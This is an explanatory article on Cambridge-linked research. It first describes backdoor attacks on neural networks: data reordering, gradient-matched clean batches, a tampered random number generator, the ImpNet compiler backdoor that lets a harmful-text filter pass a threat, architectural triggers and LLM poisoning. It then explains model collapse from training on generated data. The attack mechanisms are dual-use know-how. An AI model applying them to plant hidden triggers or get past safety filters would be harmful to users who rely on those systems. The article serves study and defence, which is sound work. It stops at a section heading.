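An attacker can also waste time and money by interfering briefly. The team let a network train normally, manipulated the order of the data only in the tenth epoch, and then returned to a random order. In the worst case, where each batch contained pictures of a single category, the network lost its progress and had not fully recovered 90 epochs later. An engineer watching the accuracy would notice a problem, but training can also stall without an attack, and few people would suspect the disk.

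### A backdoor made from clean pictures

To plant a backdoor, the attacker makes use of the fact that SGD combines the gradients of a batch into one average. If a poisoned picture would give a parameter a slope of 3, two clean pictures with slopes of 1 and 5 have the same effect. The attacker therefore works out the gradient that a batch of poisoned pictures would produce, and looks for clean pictures that minimise

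‖∇L(poisoned batch) − ∇L(clean batch)‖

An exact match is not feasible in a network with millions of parameters, so the researchers drew 300 random batches and used the closest one. They also mixed in some ordinary examples so that the network kept learning its proper task.

The researchers tested two triggers on a classifier with ten categories and counted how often a picture with the trigger got the attacker's chosen label. This happened about 10% of the time without an attack and more than 99% of the time with ordinary poisoning. When the training pictures were unaltered, a flag-like pattern worked 69–91% of the time if the attacker knew the model, depending on batch size, and 49–68% if not. A pattern of nine white lines worked only 22–34% of the time if the attacker knew the model and 16–18% if not. Accuracy on pictures without a trigger hardly changed.

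It is surprising that this works, but Shumailov and colleagues overstate it when they write that the attacker can introduce "arbitrary behaviors into any models" trained with SGD. Both triggers altered 30% of the picture, so a person would notice them, and success varied widely with the label the attacker wanted. The method also has to repeat some pictures and omit others, which a developer could detect by counting how often each picture reached the model. The same count would not reveal reordering or reshuffling.

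### Noise that is not random

The paper ended by warning that a backdoored random number generator could undermine a neural network just as it can undermine a payment network. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) tested a version of this idea in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*. Pranav Dahiya worked at Cambridge, Shumailov had moved to Oxford, and Anderson held posts at Cambridge and Edinburgh.

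Their target was randomised smoothing, a method that estimates how much an attacker would have to change a picture to change its label. The software adds random noise to the picture thousands of times and counts the labels that the network gives to the noisy copies. From these votes it calculates a certified radius:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Any change smaller than R should leave the winning label in place, with high confidence. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the dots. σ is the strength of the noise, p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the two leading labels, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. If σ is 0.25, R is about 0.32 when the votes split 90% to 10% and about 0.58 when they split 99% to 1%.

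The guarantee holds only if the noise follows a bell curve. If an attacker distorts the noise so that fewer noisy copies get a different label, the certificate overstates the picture's robustness. Dahiya and colleagues did this by altering PCG64, the default random number generator in NumPy, a widely used numerical library. The generator produces 64 bits at a time, and one of them determines whether the noise is positive or negative. In the strongest attack, they fixed this bit so that all the noise was positive.

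This raised the certified radius for one picture by a factor of 81, the figure in the paper's abstract. The effect was usually much smaller. Among pictures that kept their label, the radius rose by more than half for 28% and fell for 24%. In a separate test, the same one-sided noise also noticeably reduced accuracy, from 374 to 314 correct answers out of 500.

The researchers then ran the US standards agency NIST's test suite for cryptographic random number generators. The three most useful tests accept samples as short as 100 bits, but a sample that short contains only one or two of the bits that set the sign, so it cannot reveal the attack. With a million bits, the three tests caught every version. A test of the noise itself also caught every version they tried it on except the gentlest, which raised the radius at most sixfold. The attack can therefore be both very strong and very hard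 to detect only if the defender uses short samples.

Longer samples solve the problem for a single inspection before use, but the full suite takes hours, which is too slow for continuous testing. Dahiya and colleagues also argue that tests designed for cryptography check for the wrong property, since machine learning often needs numbers that follow a particular distribution rather than the unpredictable numbers that cryptography needs.

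The attacker has to change the software or hardware that supplies the random numbers. Dahiya and colleagues answer doubts that this is realistic by citing the US National Security Agency, which promoted a random number generator with a backdoor as a standard. The security company RSA then made it the default in one of its products. That operation targeted encryption, and Dahiya and colleagues report no real attack of this kind on machine learning.

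### A compiler that adds the backdoor

After training, a developer often uses a compiler to turn the network into efficient code for a particular chip. Ken Thompson warned in 1984 that a malicious compiler can add a backdoor that appears nowhere in the original program. In *ImpNet* (2022), Eleanor Clifford, Anderson and Mullins at Cambridge, Shumailov at Oxford and Zhao at Imperial College London applied this idea to neural networks. Unlike the Trojan Source attack, which is hidden in the program's own text, ImpNet's backdoor can't be found by reading everything the developer wrote, because the compiler adds it afterwards.

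The team modified TVM, a widely used compiler for neural networks, to add a small check to the compiled network. If the input contains a secret pattern, the check replaces the normal output with one the attacker chose. For text, the pattern can be the spacing of a common word. In one demonstration, a filter flagged a violent threat as harmful but passed a similar text with the word "and" at the right intervals. The trigger used seven intervals of up to nine tokens, which allows about 4.8 million combinations. The team searched Wikipedia for the chosen combination and found no match. For images, they changed the colours in a patch of 10 by 10 pixels by the smallest possible amount.

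The trigger worked every time, and accuracy on normal inputs did not fall. These results are unsurprising, because the attacker had written the rule into the code and the network did not have to learn it.

This backdoor is not in the training data, the network's design or its parameters, so inspecting them cannot reveal it. It does leave traces in the compiled code. In one language model, the check added about 600 lines to a function of 12,000. Clifford and colleagues think someone who knew exactly what to look for could find it, but that nobody could reliably find such backdoors in general. Another defence is to run each input twice, once with a little added noise, and raise an alarm if the answers differ completely. This doubles the computation, and an attacker could design a trigger that survives the noise.

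An attacker could distribute a compiled model or a doctored copy of the compiler. They could also hide the backdoor in useful code, such as support for another chip, that they contribute to an open-source compiler. Whether this last method works depends on how closely the project's reviewers read contributions.

### A backdoor in the network's design

*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Mikel Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) showed that if customers suspect a downloaded network, throwing away its parameters and training it again from a random start may not help. Bober-Irizar, Zhao and Mullins worked at Cambridge, Shumailov at Cambridge and the Vector Institute, and Papernot at Toronto and the Vector Institute; Anderson was not an author.

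A network's architecture is the arrangement of its layers and connections. The team added a connection that carried the original picture through a detector directly to a late layer. The detector has no trainable parameters, so training cannot switch it off by adjusting it.

The detector looks for a small black and white checkerboard. If x is the brightness of a dot, from −1 for black to 1 for white, it calculates

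(eˣ − 1)¹⁰

The formula gives about 224 for a white dot, 0 for a mid-grey one and 0.01 for a black one. The same formula with −x picks out black dots. The detector averages each result over a square of 3 by 3 dots and multiplies the two averages. With these settings, which the paper gives for a simpler first version, an all-white square scores about 2 and a checkerboard about 12,000. The checkerboard's score outweighs whatever the rest of the network has computed.

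A classifier with this design got 80.2% of ordinary pictures right, but only 10.0% of those with the checkerboard in a corner, which is no better than guessing. The team then discarded the parameters and retrained the same design on photographs of 12 celebrities, as a suspicious customer might. Retraining removed backdoors stored in the parameters, but the checkerboard still worked, and the network labelled every face that carried it as Will Smith. The attacker could not have chosen that label, because this method cannot steer a network to a particular answer.

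Unlike ImpNet, this backdoor is visible in the code that describes the network. Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest rejecting any design with this type of direct path from input to output. That is reasonable for a standard network, but the path would be harder to see in the irregular designs that automatic search programs produce. The team also tried to make such a program create backdoored designs, but the effect was too weak to be useful, and further training soon removed it.

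*Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) calls the first designs "relatively weak" and describes backdoors for large language models. Servers may process several users' requests together to save time, and a backdoored design can let one user read or control the answers to another user's requests. This makes it an attack on confidentiality as well as integrity. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, says that cleaning the data, resetting the parameters or fine-tuning (training a finished model further) is not enough to remove such backdoors.

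### Who could carry out these attacks?

Almost all these attacks require access to the victim's tools or suppliers. Someone with that access could often do something simpler, such as stealing or replacing the model. The subtle methods suit an intruder who wants to stay hidden for years, and may suit a dishonest developer even better. The lender in Anderson's story already controls the training and only has to show an auditor clean data. An auditor could respond by choosing the seed, the number from which a generator calculates its whole sequence, and checking that the lender used the resulting order.

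Ordinary poisoning is easier for outsiders. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned examples however much clean data there is. Order also mattered in its fine-tuning experiments, where the attacks worked best when the poisoned examples were spread evenly through the training and less well when they were grouped at the beginning or end. Further training on clean data eventually removed the backdoor almost completely. Backdoors planted by choosing clean pictures might fade in the same way, since they too are stored in the parameters.

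The experiments with compilers and architectures show that an attack is possible, but they don't show that anyone has used one. Attackers have tampered with machine learning software, however. Clifford and colleagues cite a case in which attackers slipped a malicious component into PyTorch, a toolkit downloaded more than 15 million times in a month.

A digital signature would not prevent most of these attacks. It can prove which company a model came from, but the company may have signed a model that its own compiler had corrupted. Clifford and colleagues therefore want developers to be able to trace and check every stage, from the data to the hardware. For safety-critical uses, they advise rejecting ready-compiled models and any proprietary compiler that the user cannot verify. They accept that this may make systems slower, and that compiler teams may have to stop supporting some chips.

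## Why do models trained on other models' output degrade?

Even training data that nobody has tampered with can corrupt a model. Developers collect much of their training text from the web, where language models write a growing share of it, so a new model may learn partly from the output of older ones. In *The Curse of Recursion*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2023) found that repeating this over many generations leads to model collapse, the loss first of rare content and then of variety.

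### From a preprint to *Nature*

The preprint came out in May 2023. In a post about it on Light Blue Touchpaper, Anderson wrote that a model trained on Mozart would produce something like Mozart without the sparkle, which he called "Salieri". He asked what the fifth or sixth generation would sound like if Salieri trained the next model, and so on. He compared generated text on the web to plastic in the oceans. He acknowledged that the writer Ted Chiang had made a similar point that February, likening ChatGPT to a blurry copy of the web and noting that copies of copies get worse.

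The researchers first called the effect "model dementia", but renamed it "model collapse" after an objection from a colleague whose father had suffered from dementia. The new name alludes to "mode collapse", a previously known fault in which an image generator produces only a few kinds of picture. The preprint's title was one of five suggestions from Bard, Google's chatbot.

*Nature* received the paper in October 2023, accepted it in May 2024 and published it that July as *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). Anderson died while it was under review, and his co-authors dedicated it to his memory. The table shows where the six authors worked and what each mainly did, besides helping to write the paper.

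| Author | Institution | Main part in the work |
|---|---|---|
| Ilia Shumailov | Oxford | Idea, mathematics and experiments |
| Zakhar Shumaylov | Cambridge, applied mathematics | Idea, mathematics and experiments on simpler models |
| Yiren Zhao | Imperial College London | Language model experiments |
| Nicolas Papernot | Toronto and the Vector Institute | Supervision |
| Ross Anderson | Cambridge, Computer Laboratory, and Edinburgh | Supervision |
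| Yarin Gal | Oxford | Supervision |

Anderson was the only author at the Computer Laboratory. The two people who proposed the idea and led the research were at Oxford and in another Cambridge department.

### Early and late collapse

A generative model produces new examples that resemble its training data. To do this, it learns a probability distribution, which specifies how likely each possible text or picture is. The unlikely ones make up the distribution's tails.

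In early collapse, the model loses information about the tails of the distribution. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and is often much less varied. Suppose a model learns to write recipes, and each later model learns from the recipes of the one before. Regional dishes that appeared only a few times would disappear in early collapse, and by late collapse almost every recipe might be for tomato pasta.

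Early collapse is harder to notice because the model's output for common cases still looks right. But Shumailov and colleagues point out that rare cases are often relevant to marginalised groups, so a model that loses them may treat those groups unfairly.

Model collapse resembles two older problems, catastrophic forgetting and data poisoning. In catastrophic forgetting, a single model gets worse at an earlier task when it learns a new one, whereas model collapse involves a series of models. Unlike data poisoning, model collapse needs no attacker. Each model may learn its training data quite well, but its predecessors have already distorted those data.

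### Three sources of error

The *Nature* paper gives three reasons why a copy differs from the original.

The main cause is what Shumailov and colleagues call statistical approximation error, which comes from learning from a finite sample. Even a very large sample gives a slightly wrong estimate. In the preprint, they drew 10 million numbers from a bell curve centred on 0 and estimated its centre at about 0.00025. The next generation starts from 0.00025 and adds its own error.

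The second is functional expressivity error, which means that the model cannot represent the data exactly. For example, a single bell curve cannot describe data with two separate peaks. The best fit puts its peak in the valley between them, where there may be hardly any data, and a larger sample does not help. By itself this error occurs only once, because the second model learns from a single bell curve, which it can represent perfectly.

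The third cause, functional approximation error, comes from imperfect training. Stochastic gradient descent may favour certain solutions, or the loss may reward the wrong thing, even with unlimited data and a model that could represent them. The preprint did not list this as a separate cause.

Errors in training can build up even without sampling error. The supplement to *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* analyses a training method that is biased towards smooth curves and has unlimited samples. Each generation smooths the previous generation's curve further, so fine detail gradually disappears.

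A more powerful model may reduce the degradation or worsen it. It can copy the true pattern more faithfully, but it can also copy more of the chance features of its training sample and pass them on to the next model.

### What each generation learns from

The general version of the theory lets the next training set mix three kinds of data:

p_next = α p_model + β p_previous + γ p_original

Here p_model is the newest model's output, p_previous is the distribution behind the previous training set, and p_original is the original human data. The weights α, β and γ add up to 1.

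In the proofs, β and γ are zero, so each model learns only from the output of the one before. The preprint and the first version in *Nature* mistakenly listed α and γ as zero, which Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025) corrected in an *Author Correction* the following March. Setting β and γ to zero matters because it removes all human data after the first generation, and developers may not train real models that way.

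### How a word disappears

The simplest case is a model that only counts words. It learns how often each word appears in its training text and writes new text by drawing words at random with those frequencies. It can represent any set of frequencies exactly and makes no mistakes in training, so its only error comes from the finite sample.

Suppose a word has a probability of 1/100 and the sample contains 100 words. The chance that the word is missing is

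(1 − 1/100)¹⁰⁰ = 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If a word is missing from one model's output, the next model trained on that output gives it a probability of zero and never produces it, so no later model can learn it. If a word happens to appear twice instead of once, its probability doubles, but it can still disappear later.

If the vocabulary has 100 equally likely words, the first sample contains about 63 of them on average, the second about 47 and the tenth about 16. The losses then slow because each remaining word is more common. Getting down to a single word takes roughly 200 generations on average.

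Shumailov and colleagues show that this process always ends with a single word, and that a word with an original probability of q eventually disappears with probability 1 − q. Changes in a word's share of the text average out to zero, so its expected share stays at q. Since its final share must be either 0 or 1, the word must survive with probability q. The word in the example therefore has a 99% chance of eventually disappearing.

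The loss also hides what the original data were like. The supplement shows two distributions with the same pair of peaks, but one distribution has much fatter tails. After resampling cuts off the rare values, the two look the same, so a later model can't be traced back to one or the other.

### How a bell curve narrows

The second example is a model that fits a normal distribution, or bell curve, to a set of numbers. Each generation estimates the curve's mean (its centre) and variance (a measure of its spread) from n samples, then draws n new samples from the fitted curve for the next generation.

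Maximum likelihood is a standard way to choose the estimates: it picks the values that make the observed data most probable. For the variance this gives

s² = (1/n) Σ (x_j − x̄)²

where x̄ is the average of the samples. The estimate is slightly too small on average, because x̄ lies in the middle of this particular sample, and the samples are closer to it than to the true mean. The expected value of s² is (n − 1)/n times the true variance. With 100 samples, each generation therefore keeps 99% of the variance on average, and after 100 generations about 37% is left, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37 here too.

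The spread still shrinks to nothing if the sum is divided by n − 1 instead of n, which makes the variance estimate unbiased, or right on average. For example, if a variance rises or falls by 50% with equal probability in each generation, its average does not change, but one rise and one fall multiply it by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Most runs therefore shrink, while a few grow enormously and keep the average up. With 100 samples per generation and the unbiased formula, the variance in a typical run falls to about 36% of the original after 100 generations. With maximum likelihood, which divides by n and so also underestimates the variance on average, it falls to about 13%.

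The main theorem in the *Nature* paper covers the unbiased case. It makes these assumptions:

- The original data can have any distribution, as long as the values in the sample are not all the same.
- Every generation fits a normal distribution, using the unbiased estimates of the mean and variance.
- The number of samples is the same in every generation.
- Each generation learns only from the samples of the one before.

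Two things then follow as the number of generations grows. The variance tends to zero with probability 1, and the expected squared distance from the original distribution tends to infinity. The distance is the Wasserstein-2 distance, which measures how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. For two normal distributions in one dimension, its square is

(μ_k − μ)² + (σ_k − σ)²

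where μ and σ are the original mean and standard deviation (the square root of the variance), and μ_k and σ_k are those of generation k.

Shumailov and colleagues' summary of the second result, that the approximation moves "arbitrarily far from the original one", is true of the average over many runs but not of a single run. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that in each run the mean settles at a finite value, because it moves less and less as the spread shrinks. The average goes to infinity only because of rare runs in which the spread first becomes very large. With maximum likelihood it would not go to infinity, since the expected squared shift of the mean can never exceed the original variance. The narrowing is therefore the more general of the two results.

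The supplement also estimates how quickly the error builds up. If M₀, M₁ and so on are the sample sizes, the expected squared distance is approximately

(3/2) σ² (1/M₀ + 1/M₁ + … + 1/M_k)

With 1,000 samples in every generation, each generation adds 0.0015σ² to the error, and the total grows without limit. It also grows without limit, though more slowly, if the sample sizes are 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and so on. If they are 1,000, 4,000, 9,000 and so on, the total never exceeds about 0.0025σ². To keep the error limited, each generation would therefore need much more data than the last.

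The researchers simulated the process for more than 1,000 generations with sample sizes from 100 to 10 million, and found significant changes in the mean and spread with fewer than about 100,000 samples. They plotted only one run for each size, so the individual curves are weak evidence, but the overall pattern fits the formula. Pooling the output of all generations and training on the whole pool made the errors smaller.

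### From handwritten digits to jackrabbits

Real generative models are much more complicated than word counts or a bell curve, so the team tested one type, a variational autoencoder, on pictures of handwritten digits. This network learns to compress each picture into a few numbers and to turn such numbers back into pictures. After nine generations of training on generated digits, the compressed numbers were bunched much more tightly around the centre. The unusual digits had gone, and the network was producing something close to an average digit.

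For the language experiment, the team used OPT-125m, a small model from Meta with 125 million parameters. It had already learned from a large amount of human text, and the team fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

Each generation worked as follows:

1. Split the original articles into blocks of 64 tokens.
2. Give each block to the current model and have it write the next 64 tokens.
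3. Collect these continuations into an artificial data set as large as the original.
4. Fine-tune the next model on the artificial data.

Model 0 learned from the real articles, and models 1 to 9 each learned from the previous model's text. The team repeated the whole experiment five times with different random seeds.

They measured the results by perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a text:

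perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p_i)

Here N is the number of tokens and p_i is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/34 would have a perplexity of 34, as if it were choosing at random among 34 tokens. A lower perplexity means better predictions. Fine-tuning lowered OPT-125m's perplexity on real Wikipedia text from 115 to 34.

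In one version of the experiment, the later models saw none of the original articles, and each went through its training data five times. Their perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points, meaning they performed worse. The paper's wording, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", describes the size of the increase, not its start and end, since model 0 already had a perplexity of 34 and the graph's scale runs from 35 to 60. The later models therefore ended up at very roughly 54 to 62. This was much worse than model 0 but still much better than the 115 before fine-tuning, so they had learned something useful from the generated text.

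In the other version, the team added a random 10% of the original human text in every generation, and each model went through its training data ten times. Performance fell only slightly. This small amount of human text seems to help a great deal, but the two versions also differed in the amount of training, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the human text.

The team then used model 0 to measure how likely the later models' text was. More and more of it was highly predictable, as the theory of early collapse would suggest, but model 0 also assigned a very low probability to a growing amount of it. The later models were losing rare human content and adding rare mistakes of their own.

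The best-known result is a single example in which the models had to continue a passage about who designed medieval church towers in England. The table combines the samples from the *Nature* paper and its supplement.

| Model | What it wrote |
|---|---|
| 0 | Discusses revival architecture, and describes an "18th-century" church that dates from the late 19th century |
| 1 | Mentions St Peter's Basilica "in Rome" or "in Buenos Aires", and wonders which pope was in office |
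| 3 | Repeats the name of St Peter's Basilica and assigns it to the Mormon church |
| 5 | Lists languages into which something has been translated |
| 7 | Quotes an interview with *The New York Times* about doing what one wants |
| 9 | Lists jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails |

The perplexity figures are better evidence than the example, which is one passage that the authors chose from a small model whose text contradicted itself even in generation 0.

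Small language models often repeat themselves, so the team checked whether repetition alone caused the decline. They reran the experiment with a penalty for repeating phrases. The models avoided repeats by choosing less suitable words, and perplexity doubled compared with the original experiment. Repetition was therefore not the whole cause, although the penalty also distorted the text.

The models generated text with beam search, which keeps the five most promising continuations at each step and finally picks the most probable one. This may also have contributed to the degradation, because beam search favours common phrases from the start, whereas the proofs assume that each model's output is a random sample.

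The *Nature* paper describes collapse as universal across families of models, a broader claim than its language experiment supports. The preprint reports that fine-tuned models showed "only early signs" of collapse. Every model in the experiment began with knowledge from human text, and every continuation began with a real passage, both of which probably limited the decline. Training each generation from scratch might have produced a stronger effect. The authors say they could easily have shown this, but decided against it partly because of the carbon emissions from training a large model.

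### How fast does collapse happen?

Suresh, at Google Research in New York, and Thangaraj and Khandavally, at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, worked out how quickly simple models degrade when each learns only from the previous model's output. A proof that models eventually degrade leaves open how many generations it takes.

For words, the speed depends on how often the word occurred in the original text. If it occurred c times, Suresh and colleagues show that the chance that it survives k generations is at least

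1 − e^(−c/k)

A word that occurred 1,000 times has a better than 99.99% chance of surviving 100 generations. Under a more exact formula, a word that occurred only once in a large collection has about a 16% chance of surviving ten generations. How long a word lasts is roughly proportional to its original count.

They compared the formula with simulations on wikitext2, the text collection used in the *Nature* paper. Their models predicted words from counts of short word sequences and generated a million tokens in each generation. The formula assumes that the model treats every word separately, but it also worked well for models that used longer sequences. An earlier analysis by Seddik and colleagues covered only the final stage, in which a single word is left. Reaching that stage with a million tokens per generation would take on the order of a million generations.

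For a normal distribution, the time to collapse is roughly proportional to the number of samples. Suresh and colleagues prove that

P(σ_k > ε) ≤ (σ₀/ε) × e^(−k/(4n − 1))

where σ₀ is the standard deviation at the start, σ_k is the one after k generations, and ε is any small threshold. With 100 samples, this guarantees that after about 2,100 generations there is a 95% chance that the standard deviation has fallen below a tenth of its original value. The guarantee is cautious, and a typical run gets there after about 460. With a million samples, the variance in a typical run would take about 690,000 generations just to halve. The bound also holds for maximum likelihood, and a mixture of two normal distributions collapses at a similar rate.

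These results fit early collapse better than late collapse. Even with a huge data set, the rarest words disappear within a few generations, because a word's survival depends on how many times it occurs rather than on the size of the data set. Sampling error alone would take so long to erode common words and the overall spread that it would hardly affect them in practice.

Anderson wrote in his blog post that text becomes garbage "within a few generations", and the language experiment showed a clear decline after nine. Sampling error can explain the loss of rare words, but it acts too slowly to explain why a model stops writing about churches and lists jackrabbits instead. The other errors, from imperfect training and from the method used to select each word, probably caused more of the decline. The slow rates reported by Suresh and colleagues apply to models that estimate frequencies almost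 as well as the data allow, and they say only that language models would lose common words slowly if they came close to that standard.

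## Does model collapse threaten the language models people use?

The proofs of model collapse, and the worst of the language results, assume that each model learns only from the previous model's output. But developers usually keep the text they already have and add to it, so machine-written text accumulates alongside human text instead of replacing it. In April 2024, three months before the *Nature* paper came out, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, who were mostly at Stanford and included no one from Cambridge, reported in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that this difference is enough to prevent collapse.

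### What happens when the old data stay

They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of very simple children's stories with 470 million tokens. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size to train the next one. In one version of the experiment, the new stories replaced the old ones. In another, they were added to the old ones, so the fourth model learned from the original stories and three generated collections.

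The table shows the loss on test stories. This loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so an increase of 0.7 roughly doubles the perplexity.

| Model | First model | Fourth model, data accumulated | Fourth model, data replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| The same, favouring likely words | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 |
| Llama 2, 42 million parameters | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 |
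| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

The second row shows a test in which the team lowered the "temperature" setting, which makes a model choose its most likely words more often. With replacement, the loss reached 9.85 by the tenth generation. This supports the suspicion that beam search, which also favours likely words, made the decline in the *Nature* experiment worse.

The slight improvement under accumulation probably comes from extra training, since the fourth GPT-2 model was trained on four times as much text. But more text alone did not prevent the decline. When the researchers trained the fourth model on an equally large collection generated entirely by the third, its loss still rose to 2.18.

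GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories. The experiment shows that a chain of models can preserve its starting material, but this material was simple and had few rare words or subjects to lose.

A test on photographs of faces gave a less reassuring result. Networks that learned only from their predecessor's pictures ended up producing a single type of face. Networks that also learned from the old pictures still produced varied faces, but without details such as glasses and accessories. Such a network could still reproduce glasses when the researchers gave it a real photograph of someone wearing them, so it had kept the ability to represent glasses but rarely produced them unprompted.

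### Ten units of error, or about one and a half

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with a model simple enough to solve exactly. It starts with T examples. Each has d input numbers x and a target y = x·w + noise, where w is the true rule and the noise has variance σ². A program estimates w, uses its estimate to calculate new targets for the same inputs, adds fresh noise, and passes the results to the next generation.

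If the new targets replace the old ones, the expected squared error after n generations is

error = σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n

as Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe had already shown. If the data accumulate, it is

error = σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The squares appear because the newest batch makes up only 1/i of the data in generation i. Its noise therefore moves the estimate 1/i as far as it would alone, and adds 1/i² as much to the squared error. The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations follow.

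Suppose the first generation has an error of one unit. After ten generations, the error is 10 units if each generation's data replaces the old data, and about 1.55 if the new data is added to the old. If each generation instead gets a larger data set written entirely by its predecessor, the error is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10, or about 2.93, and it keeps growing slowly without limit. Keeping the old data protects the model, even though only a tenth of the examples are real by the tenth generation and nobody has to know which ones they are.

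The result depends on the noise being random, so that errors from different generations partly cancel. If every generation shifted its targets in the same direction, the shifts would add up as 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, a sum that grows without limit. A method that always favours common phrases could cause such a shift. The proof also assumes that each generation trains on all the data accumulated so far, whereas a developer with a fixed budget may train on only a sample of it. In experiments with such sampling, the test error seems to level off, but when Stanford researchers reviewed the question in 2025, nobody had proved that it must.

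### Replies and complications

In the *Nature* paper, Shumailov and colleagues advised developers to guard against collapse by preserving access to the original data and to new text that no model had written. They thought companies that had collected their data before machine-written text became common would have an advantage, and suggested that developers share information about where text comes from. An archive of older text solves only part of the problem, because it doesn't cover later events or include words people have started using since.

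A much more pessimistic result comes from Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*. Working at Meta, New York University and the University of California, Los Angeles, they found that even 1% of synthetic data, meaning data generated by a model, can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. In their simplest case, with N training examples,

error ≈ σ²d/N + p²c²

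where p is the synthetic share and c² measures how far the rule behind the synthetic data differs from the true one. More data reduce the first term but not the second. If p is 0.01 and both c² and σ² are 1, the second term is only 0.0001, and the first is larger until N reaches 10,000 times d. If half the data are synthetic, the second term is 0.25, and the two are equal when N is only four times d. *Context Collapse* (2026) quotes the threshold as 0.1% instead of 1%. The exact figure matters little, because the formula gives a limit for any fixed share, and a tiny one for a tiny share.

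This conclusion depends on the assumptions that the synthetic share stays the same as the data grow and that the synthetic examples stay equally wrong. In the accumulation model, the errors are random and partly average out, so the two results do not contradict each other. Dohmatob and colleagues also count as synthetic any data that differ in distribution from the test data, which could include outdated or careless human writing. In their test on GPT-2, adding generated stories slowed the improvement. They predicted that the improvement would eventually stop.

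Real models learn from one another's output as well as their own. Vu, Reeves and Wenger examined the published histories of the GPT, Llama and Phi models in a 2025 study from Duke University, *What happens when generative AI models train recursively*. They found signs that developers reuse old data and add new text from the web. They then modelled several developers who each have some private human data and all train on a shared supply of generated text. This can help a model, because another company's output may contain knowledge that its own data lack, but it can also make the models more alike on the tasks they share. Both effects depend on the developers starting with different data, and the models become less useful to each other as those differences disappear.

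The structure of such a network also matters. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) shows that, in its setting, a model can learn entirely from synthetic data without collapsing if its source is stable. The model collapses if there is a path to it from models with no stable source of their own. This result depends on some sources staying anchored to reliable data. A variety of sources may also help. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that a model trained on a few synthetic sources is more fragile than one trained on many.

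Developers can also filter generated text before training on it. Filtering works best when it uses information the model lacks, such as whether a generated program gives the right answer when run. A filter that keeps the text another model rates most plausible may remove unusual but correct text along with the mistakes. No filter can restore a word that the model has stopped producing. In 2024, Dohmatob and colleagues still knew of no rigorous study of how well filtering prevents collapse.

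### What counts as collapse?

Some of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) read 28 papers on the subject for *Position* and found eight definitions. Two of the four authors had also worked on the accumulation study, so they were partly defending their own results, but their examples show that the confusion is real. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse, because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same graph that the generator had avoided collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

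The table groups the eight definitions and gives Schaeffer and colleagues' forecast for large models trained on a growing mixture of human and synthetic text.

| Meaning of "collapse" | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Average error rises catastrophically, or without limit | Will not happen |
| Average error rises at all | No separate forecast |
| Rare content disappears, or whole types of content disappear or blur together | Will happen, but how much and how fast is unclear |
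| Additional data help less than before | May happen |
| Variety shrinks to nothing, or models invent content unlike anything in the original data | No separate forecast |

They also criticise the 2023 preprint for mixing definitions, because its language experiment counts invented content as collapse although neither of its own definitions covers that. They add that perplexity eventually levelled off in that experiment, so the experiment did not show an endless decline.

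*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) objects to judging collapse by average error over many hypothetical training runs, since a developer normally trains a large model once. It defines collapse by what almost certainly happens in a single run. On that definition, a model can lose its variety even if the forecast is right that average error will stay under control.

### Synthetic data by design

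Many developers now generate training text deliberately. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) ran the largest published test of this for general training, reported in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. Working at Meta, they trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, and measured the loss mainly on human-written text.

They tried two kinds of synthetic text, both written by a model with 7 billion parameters. For the first, the model rewrote real web pages in clearer English or as questions and answers. For the second, it wrote new "textbook" chapters from a few keywords or an outline. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Rewritten pages alone gave no such advantage.

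Textbooks alone did noticeably worse than web text. A mixture with one-third textbooks beat web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two-thirds did worse again. A likely reason textbooks and rewritten pages differed is that a rewritten page keeps its human author's knowledge, while a textbook written from an outline contains mostly what the model learned in training. Synthetic text written by a larger model was not necessarily better for training.

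The study covers only one round of training, so it can't show what happens when the resulting models generate the next data set. It shows that synthetic text is not automatically harmful, and that both its type and its share matter. Its projections suggest that larger models perform less well with a high share of synthetic text.

Kang and colleagues note that Microsoft credited synthetic data with improving its Phi-4 model's reasoning, but also warned of weaker factual knowledge and more invented answers. They also describe a separate stage of training at Meta that uses synthetic reasoning examples. NVIDIA develops tools for synthetic data, including the one described in *NeMo Data Designer* (2026). It also publishes synthetic "personas", invented people whose characteristics follow real-world statistics, and uses them to train its Nemotron models. Personas could make generated text more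 varied, but only in the characteristics that their designers thought to include.

### How much of the web is machine-written?

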